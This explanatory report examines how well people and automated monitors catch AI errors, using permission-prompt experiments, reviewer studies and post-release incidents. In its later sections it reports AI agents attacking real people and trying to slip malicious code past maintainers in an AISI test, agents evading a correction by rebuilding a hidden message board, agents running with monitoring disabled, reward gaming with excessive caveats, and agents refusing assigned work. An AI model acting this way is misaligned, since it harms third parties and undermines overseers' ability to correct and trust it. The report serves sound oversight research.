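The hit rate is the same as the catch rate. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An employee who catches 84% of wrong edits and blocks 16% of good ones therefore has a *d′* of about 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who blocks edits at random has a *d′* of 0.

The threshold is a separate matter from sensitivity. Here is the same employee, with a *d′* of 2, reviewing 10,000 edits of which 10 are wrong:

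| Threshold for blocking | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong edits caught | Good edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 16% | about 8 | 1,585 |
| Middle | 50% | 2.3% | 5 | 227 |
| High | 16% | 0.13% | about 2 | 13 |

An employee who blocked 1,585 good edits to stop eight wrong ones would soon hear complaints and would probably raise the threshold for blocking. If the employee wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, the best threshold would catch less than 1% of the wrong edits. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would catch 44%. If half of all edits were wrong and both mistakes counted equally, an employee with the same ability would catch 84%.

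A low catch rate can result from low sensitivity or from a high threshold for flagging errors, and the two need different remedies. Better information or more practice can raise sensitivity. To lower the threshold, a company has to convince reviewers that misses matter more than they thought, or make false alarms less consequential.

Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who must decide how long to look for a defect in an AI's draft. If it takes five minutes on average to find a defect that is there, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that slips through, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the AI errs will check just long enough to reduce the share of drafts with defects to that level. A better model then makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its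 defect rate falls below 0.85% and the worker stops checking.

The danger is that workers misjudge the error rate. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes a task but adds 33 minutes to the total time, including the time someone spends dealing with the extra defects. This result holds only while errors are common enough for that worker to do some checking. The model describes ideal workers, and Lijo tested it on AI reviewers rather than people.

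### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request from a coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, approving or rejecting the agent's requests. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

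The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the classifier that checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both the testers and auto mode missed 110 of them. With this many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points.

People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

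Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their *d′* or say which remedy they needed. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands early on, their *d′* was about 0.9, which is poor. If that rate later fell to about 0.5%, the whole decline in catches could be explained by the testers becoming much less inclined to reject anything, with no loss of sensitivity. If the rate stayed at 3%, they had stopped distinguishing bad commands from harmless ones.

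The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Being watched may have made them more careful than usual. But the code was not theirs, and they would not have to restore anything the agent deleted. Employees whose own signed contracts are in the folder have more reason to read the prompt and know better which files matter. The result is strong evidence about people who approve routine requests in a project they have no stake in. It provides little evidence about careful experts working on systems they own, and Anthropic does not break the results down by skill.

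Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this analysis covered real users with something to lose. But these users chose their own settings, and people may well keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

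The 89% is the classifier's catch rate for planted commands that were obviously dangerous, not for all bad actions. Many real errors are ordinary commands that the user did not authorise. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested the automatic checkers in three coding agents on actions outside the scope of the user's request, and found that the checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of these actions. People might miss most of them too, but Anthropic's experiment did not include such actions.

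### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users approve individual actions by reflex.

The rejection rates alone cannot establish that, because even a perfect reviewer would approve almost every action if dangerous ones were rare. Plans more often contain something the user would like changed, and a user who expects to find something wrong has good reason to reject more readily. The planted commands are much better evidence of reflexive approval, but Anthropic reports no equivalent test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

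People may do better with plans, because a plan arrives once, before the work begins, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. For the contracts agent, "replace all signed versions with the new prices" is easier to reject as a line in a plan than as the sixtieth request to save a file. But reviewing a plan can't catch errors the agent makes later, such as misreading a discount clause halfway through.

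Experienced users seem to have moved away from approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits in advance, follow the work as it happens or review the result, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they have. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A careful expert's approval record might therefore look much like a careless one's, because careful experts may set limits, interrupt the agent or review its work instead of checking each action.

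### Where careful checking goes wrong

A programmer overseeing an agent has to check its code for errors as well as read its commands. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the required tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a defect that those tests did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

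Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They had tried to check their work in nearly every case:

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it as a result | 26 |

They fixed two more without going through all these stages. The largest drop-off came when participants chose what to check. Many reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example would not expose this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen at once that the balance was not zero.

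Participants' confidence was not a good indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the last figure is rough because there were only seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The advanced programmers' rate is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the testers in that study had to notice one planted command in the middle of other work, while a third of the tasks here contained a silent defect.

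Feedback may help too. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. More participants recognised the defect when they saw evidence of it, though they did not check more often. Practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues also saw signs that the benefit of seeing a visible failure fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the evidence is weak.

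A better display does not necessarily improve accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence is a drawback if it makes people stop checking sooner.

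### Adding a person to a better predictor

The programmers had no machine judgment to compare with their own. In many other jobs, a system gives its answer first and the reviewer has to decide when to disagree with it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this with 554 laypeople recruited online. Each read profiles of 25 people arrested in the United States and estimated the chance that they would commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. A control group worked without help, while the other group also saw a risk score from a statistical model. Everyone in the profiles had been released, so the researchers knew what had happened.

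Each estimate's score was 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so a perfect prediction scored 1 and a prediction of 50% always scored 0.75. A false positive here is a predicted risk of at least 50% for someone who then broke no conditions.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the risk score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
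| Risk score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People predicted more accurately with the risk score than without it, but less accurately than the model alone. Only 24% of those who saw the score did better than the model over their 25 cases. More confident participants did worse on average, and participants could not tell how accurate the model had been on the cases they saw. They raised the predicted risk above the model's in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

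The participants were laypeople with little to add, and without the model they did barely better than someone who answered 50% every time. Judges might do better, though they too would have to know when the model is wrong. In a second experiment, Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting the score, for loans as well as pretrial release (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). Some made people's predictions more accurate, but none got people to rely on the model more when it was accurate and less when it was not.

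A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a difficulty for review during use, because companies usually automate the work that a system does well. But an average over so many different tasks cannot show whether review will help in a particular case. A reviewer who only has to veto disasters also has a different job from one who revises every prediction.

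Medical imaging allows a more direct test of automation bias, because researchers can show doctors a wrong suggestion and see who follows it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Some markings pointed to aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that were not there.

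| Readers' experience | Scans rated unremarkable without AI | With a false AI marking |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the last row does not prove that experts are immune. In a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists considerably less accurate. Experience seems to offer partial protection that varies by task.

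The false markings led these readers to see problems that were not there. The contracts agent presents every edit as correct, so automation bias instead leads the employee reviewing its work to miss errors. Missed errors are harder to notice afterwards than false alarms.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a trial in which radiologists and AI shared the work of screening for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned, between April 2021 and December 2022, to screening with AI support or to the European standard of having two radiologists read every mammogram.

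The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. At least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports.

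| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists did this with much less reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44% reduction in workload, from two readings per woman to slightly more than one.

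The AI-supported arrangement caught more cancers because it was better at telling them from healthy tissue, not simply because it recalled more women. With a false alarm rate of 1.5%, catching 73.8% of cancers gives a *d′*, the signal detection measure of this ability, of about 2.8, and catching 80.5% gives about 3.0. Without any AI, pairs of radiologists still found about three-quarters of the cancers in a population where roughly seven women in 1,000 had one, so reviewers don't necessarily fail just because what they are looking for is rare.

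The measured gain may overstate the benefit. Researchers can count only diagnosed cancers, and AI-supported screening found more of them in total. If some would never have caused symptoms, finding them raises the catch rate without helping anyone. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better measure of harmful misses. They were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure.

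The Swedish trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. It also did not compare AI-supported radiologists with AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. ScreenTrustCAD, another study described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many. The difference between these figures may be due to chance.

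Sorting the cases may itself have affected how radiologists read them. When an AI sends the riskiest mammograms to a separate list, cancers become more common on that list, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that this may shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing. The shift could be useful on the high-risk list, where a second look is most valuable, but on the low-risk list it could make the only reader less inclined to recall patients. A company that sends its agent's riskiest edits to a specialist should expect the same two effects.

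### Can reviewers stay good at it?

The radiologists in the trial had years of experience, and nobody knows how well doctors who learn the job alongside AI will read images without it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model what happens to an organisation's ability to check work when an automatic checker does most of the checking. While the checker works, extra human skill prevents few additional errors, so the organisation spends less on practice, and less still as the checker improves. In the model, managers foresee that skill will fade but accept this because the checker usually makes up for it.

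Their illustration compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of their automatic checker. A period is an abstract unit of time.

| Quality of checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

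These numbers come from a simulation rather than a real organisation, and they depend on assumptions about how fast skill fades, how much practice costs and how often the checker fails. The model also assumes that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other. If skilled people instead benefited more from a good checker than unskilled people, a better checker might give the organisation a reason to keep people in practice.

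In this model, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors over the long run and the one with the worst misses 15.0%, so managers are right, on average, to choose the best checker. It is a bad choice only if the checker's failures are especially dangerous, for instance because an attacker waits for one. Managers can also reduce the number of missed errors during an outage by lowering the threshold for flagging work. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start rather than 21.5%.

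Retraining that starts when the checker fails won't help at first. If skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organisation needs about 37% more skill than the minimum when the failure begins (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37) to avoid falling short before the training takes effect.

Actual skill loss has been measured much less. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have tried less hard or seen different patients. A study of 126 airline pilots found that recent flight practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach.

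Some regulators already require practice. To stay active, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Reviewers of AI systems could have a similar rule, but Gan and Gan would base the minimum on the errors people can still catch unaided rather than on hours. That is harder to measure, because a test with 100 wrong and 100 good cases estimates *d′* only to within about half a unit either way, which is enough to detect a serious gap but not a small yearly decline.

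### Why some reviewers do better

The Swedish radiologists were trained to read the original images they judged, and their whole task was to find cancer. The AI also directed a second reader to the cases most likely to contain a cancer. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw a line of text asking for permission while they were trying to get coding done, which the prompts interrupted. They had no stake in the project their approval would affect, and nothing directed them to the dangerous command, which looked like any other request in a long series.

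The other experiments support some of these explanations. More skilled programmers fixed more defects, and experience kept at least some radiologists from being misled by false markings. Laypeople who knew little about predicting crime made a risk score worse. Attention and effort matter too, but effort is not enough, since some programmers spent time on the wrong check. A reviewer also needs to know what could be wrong and have evidence that would reveal it.

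For the contracts agent, this favours giving a contract specialist a short list of risky edits, with the customer's terms beside each one. An office worker who approves every file operation between other jobs is more like Anthropic's testers. But comparing radiologists with the testers cannot show which difference matters most, because their jobs differ in almost every way. Companies could keep the prompts and send them to the files' owners if the main cause were reviewers' stake in the work, but the owners would soon do badly too if it were the number of prompts.

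A field experiment could separate these explanations. A company would randomly assign developers who use an agent on real projects to review every action, review only irreversible ones, or leave approval to a classifier. Some would work on code they own and others on a colleague's. As in Anthropic's study, the researchers would occasionally change the text of an approval prompt to show a dangerous command, without letting it run. Independent experts would also judge a sample of the real actions that developers approved and rejected, which would give the false alarm rate that Anthropic did not report.

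The planted commands would have to be rare, perhaps one in 500 prompts, or developers would start looking for them. About 100 planted commands in each group would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 30% fairly reliably. That means 50,000 prompts per group, or 25 developers seeing 100 prompts a day for 20 working days. Each developer would see about four planted commands, and careful developers would tend to catch several, so a real trial would need more people. Comparing owners with non-owners would require still more.

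A month is too short to measure loss of skill. Gan and Gan propose measuring it by introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and regularly testing everyone without it. Results from teams still waiting for the tool would show how much performance changes for other reasons, which the colonoscopy study could not show.

If developers caught 60% of dangerous commands in their own code, even late in the day, most of the failure in Anthropic's study would be due to testing people who had nothing at stake, and approval by the code's owners would be a safeguard worth keeping. If they caught only 15%, companies would do better to remove the agent's permission to take irreversible actions than to keep asking for approval.

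## How well are errors found and corrected after release?

Some wrong edits will get past both the testers and the employee who approves them. The company can then only limit the damage and try to keep the error from happening again. It is hard to judge how well organisations do this, because most of their detailed published accounts concern safety tests or their own staff's use of AI rather than public products.

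### From a complaint to a new test

When a customer finds the wrong terms in a contract, the company has seven things to do:

| Step | What the company does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Receives a complaint, or a warning from a program that monitors edits | The customer never rereads the contract, and the program does not check prices |
| Triage | Decides which reports deserve a closer look | A busy employee takes a real error for a misunderstanding |
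| Investigation | Traces the wrong price to the step where it arose | The engineer stops at the last visible mistake |
| Containment | Suspends the agent and looks for other damaged contracts | The agent keeps editing while people discuss what to do |
| Correction | Restores the contracts and repairs the agent | Staff repair the contracts but leave the cause in place |
| Notice | Tells every affected customer | Only the customer who complained hears about it |
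| New test | Adds the case to the tests for the next version | The test covers that one contract and no similar ones |

An agent keeps working while people investigate it, so it is often better to suspend it before looking for the cause. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so faster detection would hardly have shortened it.

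A reviewer can also look at a real problem and dismiss it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening with training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Automatic monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly treated the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should help if the reviewers were too hasty, but they will also need better evidence if they could not recognise the flaws.

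Failures can also be hard to investigate because an agent's first error may come long before anyone can see its effects. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The first error typically arose about a fifth of the way through a run, and the visible failure came much later. Human labellers had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of these runs, and in 37 of those 88 the language model traced the failure to an earlier step. The labellers had a slightly different task, which was to find the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Even so, an engineer who works backwards from a visible failure could easily stop at a later error and miss the first one.

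A good correction undoes the damage and fixes its cause. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had started addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before these habits appeared, which lost three days of training, and changed the environments that had taught them. If it had only restored the old copy, the model could have picked up the same habits again.

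A developer can't warn the people affected by an incident until it finds the incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a test. Anthropic's first search missed the incident, and Anthropic only found it in August. It has since notified everyone affected, but the organisation had gone more than six months without a warning from Anthropic.

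### What staged release can limit

In a staged release, a company gives a system to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm an error can do while people are still finding and correcting it.

Suppose the contracts agent would make 10,000 edits a day if every customer had it, and that one edit in 1,000 is wrong. Suppose also that customers notice and report one wrong price in 20, and that the company takes five days after the first complaint to stop the agent.

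| | 5% of customers | All customers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edits per day | 0.5 | 10 |
| Average wait for the first complaint | 40 days | 2 days |
| Wrong edits by then | 20 | 20 |
| Further wrong edits before the agent stops | 2.5 | 50 |
| Total wrong edits | 22.5 | 70 |

The smaller release cuts the total by two-thirds, but the entire reduction comes after the first complaint. It takes about 20 wrong edits to produce a complaint whether 5% or 100% of customers have the agent. With fewer customers, those 20 take longer to accumulate.

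After two weeks with 5% of customers, the agent will have made about seven wrong edits, and the chance that nobody has complained is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. An impatient company would probably mistake the silence for a good sign and release the agent to everyone.

A small release is much more useful if staff check the agent's edits themselves. At this stage the agent makes only 500 edits a day, and a few employees could compare these with the customers' terms. If they recognised every error, they would find the first after about two days on average, instead of waiting 40 days for a complaint. Checking every edit after the full release would take 20 times as many people.

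Even full checking will not reveal a sufficiently rare fault. If one edit in 100,000 is wrong, the small release will produce an error only about once every 200 days. The first customers may also differ from the rest, for instance because the company chose those with the simplest contracts. The stages have to last long enough for people to act on what they learn. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day, before the problem was clear.

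### How few cases people see

Checking every action is impossible for the largest AI developers, whose own staff run agents on an enormous scale. Pistillo and colleagues estimate how much of this activity people review at Anthropic. The unit is a transcript, the record of an agent's session:

| | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| Covered by automatic monitoring | 50 to 100 million |
| Flagged by the monitors | about 100,000 |
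| Reviewed by people | about 50 |

People therefore review about one flag in 2,000, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

Pistillo and colleagues take the number of flags from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and the 50 reviews from its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic says its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts. The calculation covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, not customers' use of Claude. Anthropic was also extending its monitoring to more internal agents that August, so the number of flags may have grown after it counted the reviews.

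Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions were escalated for review. They base this on OpenAI's *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (March 2026). OpenAI's share looks at least ten times larger than Anthropic's, but the comparison means little because the companies may count sessions differently, and people do not necessarily read every session that software escalates.

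Fifty reviews a week might be enough, despite being a tiny share, if the monitors caught every serious problem and the filters discarded only false alarms. But people see only what the earlier steps pass on. At Anthropic, software filters the flags and AI summarises them before anyone chooses which to review. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of serious problems, the filters keep half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they receive. Together, these steps catch 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of serious problems. A company that tested only its reviewers would measure 80% and would not know that 55% of serious problems never reached them.

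Neither company has published figures that would settle this. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. A good first check would be to have people read a random sample of the flags that the software discarded. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, that would rule out only a rate of serious cases above about 1%, by the same calculation as for clean tests before release. Among 100,000 flags a week, up to about 1,000 could still be serious.

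Some failures are never flagged. In one case, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and Anthropic's staff noticed only in a manual review three days later, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. Monitoring software can also miss whole sessions. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have started work with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges simple ways to disable its own monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's safety argument using only the company's report, so the reviewers could not test the monitoring themselves.

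A sudden incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 genuine flags. At 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company would surely assign more reviewers, but nobody has shown how quickly the larger team could catch up.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people. The incident is a rare chance to follow detection and containment closely. The institute had set agents a security challenge and run it 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that the models are not available to the public in this configuration.

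In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

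AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began checking the agent's work within minutes and soon found the attempted code change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models. Staff then spent days reviewing the other runs, with software scanning the transcripts and experts reading them.

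An hour is fast, but that hour started at the alert. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. An unusual network connection triggered the alert, and an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued longer.

Stopping the agents also did not remove what they had left online. One had publicly offered to cooperate with others attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. AISI had to work with GitHub to clear these up and tell the affected users, and it also contacted other affected parties. Similarly, if a company's contracts agent has already copied a wrong price into shared templates, the company still has to correct the templates and tell those affected after it suspends the agent.

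The maintainer who refused the code was the last safeguard, and had no part in the test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. Relying on a stranger to be equally careful next time would be a mistake.

People disagree about what went wrong. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the common failure in this and other recent incidents was a lack of monitoring. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute places more emphasis on the people who told agents to hack and gave them the means. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, defends the experiment as reasonable practice but worries that agents from several developers keep using methods nobody authorised. AISI's findings partly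 support each view. Some prompts wrongly made it seem that agents could complete the task only by going out of bounds, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and will give agents internet access only when a test needs it. Anthropic has built a classifier for its own tests that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These changes address the slowest part of the July response, the days before anyone knew about the incident. The incident cannot show how often such monitoring will work, because nobody knows how many similar episodes have gone undetected. AISI is auditing its earlier tests for such episodes.

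### Do clinicians keep watching medical AI?

Hospital staff often find out what was really wrong with a patient, which can help them notice an AI system's errors after release, but they have to report what they find and somebody has to collect the reports. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing.

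Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism. The studies may also have left out oversight that existed, since researchers often write up a deployment soon after it starts, when there is little follow-up to describe. Yesil's claim that oversight "vanishes" at launch goes further than the finding supports, because the finding concerns only what the studies reported.

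Other research suggests that the gap is real, at least in published guidance. Evans (2026) reviewed guidance on developing and evaluating software that supports clinical decisions, and found no framework that suggested involving health professionals in surveillance once the product is on the market. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, call the evidence on particular monitoring methods sparse and heterogeneous, so a hospital that wanted to monitor these products well would have little guidance or evidence to draw on.

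It would also need to collect cases for a long time. Suppose a hospital sees 20 brain bleeds a month and uses a tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans but misses 5% of real bleeds, or one a month on average. New scanners then raise the miss rate to 10%, or two a month. The hospital cannot conclude much from a single month with two misses, because the original tool would miss at least that many about one month in four. Over a year, the difference between 12 expected misses and 24 is much easier to see, provided that clinicians record every miss. Several hospitals that pooled their records could see it sooner.

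### Harm that cannot be undone

Better records would protect later patients, but they cannot help a patient whom a missed bleed has already permanently harmed. Correction is most valuable when the harm is reversible or still growing. The contracts company can restore a damaged draft but cannot recall an emailed contract. Some harm can be only partly undone. The company can refund a customer who paid the wrong price, but the customer may not come back.

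Restoring an AI agent is harder than restoring a file. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Resetting an agent can also add to the harm, because the agent may repeat an action it has already completed, such as a payment.

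A reset also does not reverse what the agent did to other systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Clearing its memory would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

In the same study, something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the underlying error. This is weak evidence of how often correction works, because the study included only runs that failed. If an agent had noticed and repaired its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The 35 runs that a reset could have saved are better evidence, although that count relies on a language model's judgement.

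For irreversible actions, speed matters more than the quality of the investigation. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic almost always review a selected transcript within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That may be soon enough to catch an agent gradually spoiling a research project, but too late to stop an email from being sent. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic therefore makes separate assessments of reversible and irreversible threats, and lists measures that block an action separately from later monitoring.

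### Did the correction work?

One of OpenAI's corrections failed. Its researchers said in August 2026 that agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, an AI platform, had been using an internal software store as a message board, Scientific American reports. OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the agents' credentials and deleted the board. The agents then re-created the board by another method and resumed collaborating, which a test that looked only for the original board would have missed.

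Companies need to record errors by failure mode and cause, so that a new version of an old problem counts as a recurrence. They should also run each new test on the faulty version of the system. If the faulty version passes, the test does not detect the error, and a pass from the repaired version is not evidence that the repair worked.

Counting recurrences also requires a record of how much people used the system before and after the correction. If the contracts agent made 10 wrong edits in 100,000 before a repair, then 10,000 edits without an error afterwards are weak evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired agent would have about a 37% chance of the same result. With 30,000 error-free edits, that chance falls to 5%.

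The number of errors found also depends on how thoroughly people looked. Suppose a repair halves the agent's wrong edits from 20 to 10 in every 100,000, while better monitoring raises the share the company finds from 30% to 60%. The company will find six wrong edits both before and after the repair, which will seem to have done nothing. If the monitoring gets worse, a useless repair can look like a success. To avoid both mistakes, staff can check a random sample of edits in the same way before and after the change. They should also record how long each repair took, since a company may prevent a recurrence only after months of further damage.

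Anthropic has published an error rate and a target for reducing it, which other developers could copy. Its training system sometimes accidentally used a model's private reasoning to calculate rewards, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. According to Webull, the company estimates that this affected at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and aims to bring the rate below 0.1%. If Anthropic measures later models the same way, anyone will be able to see whether the correction worked.

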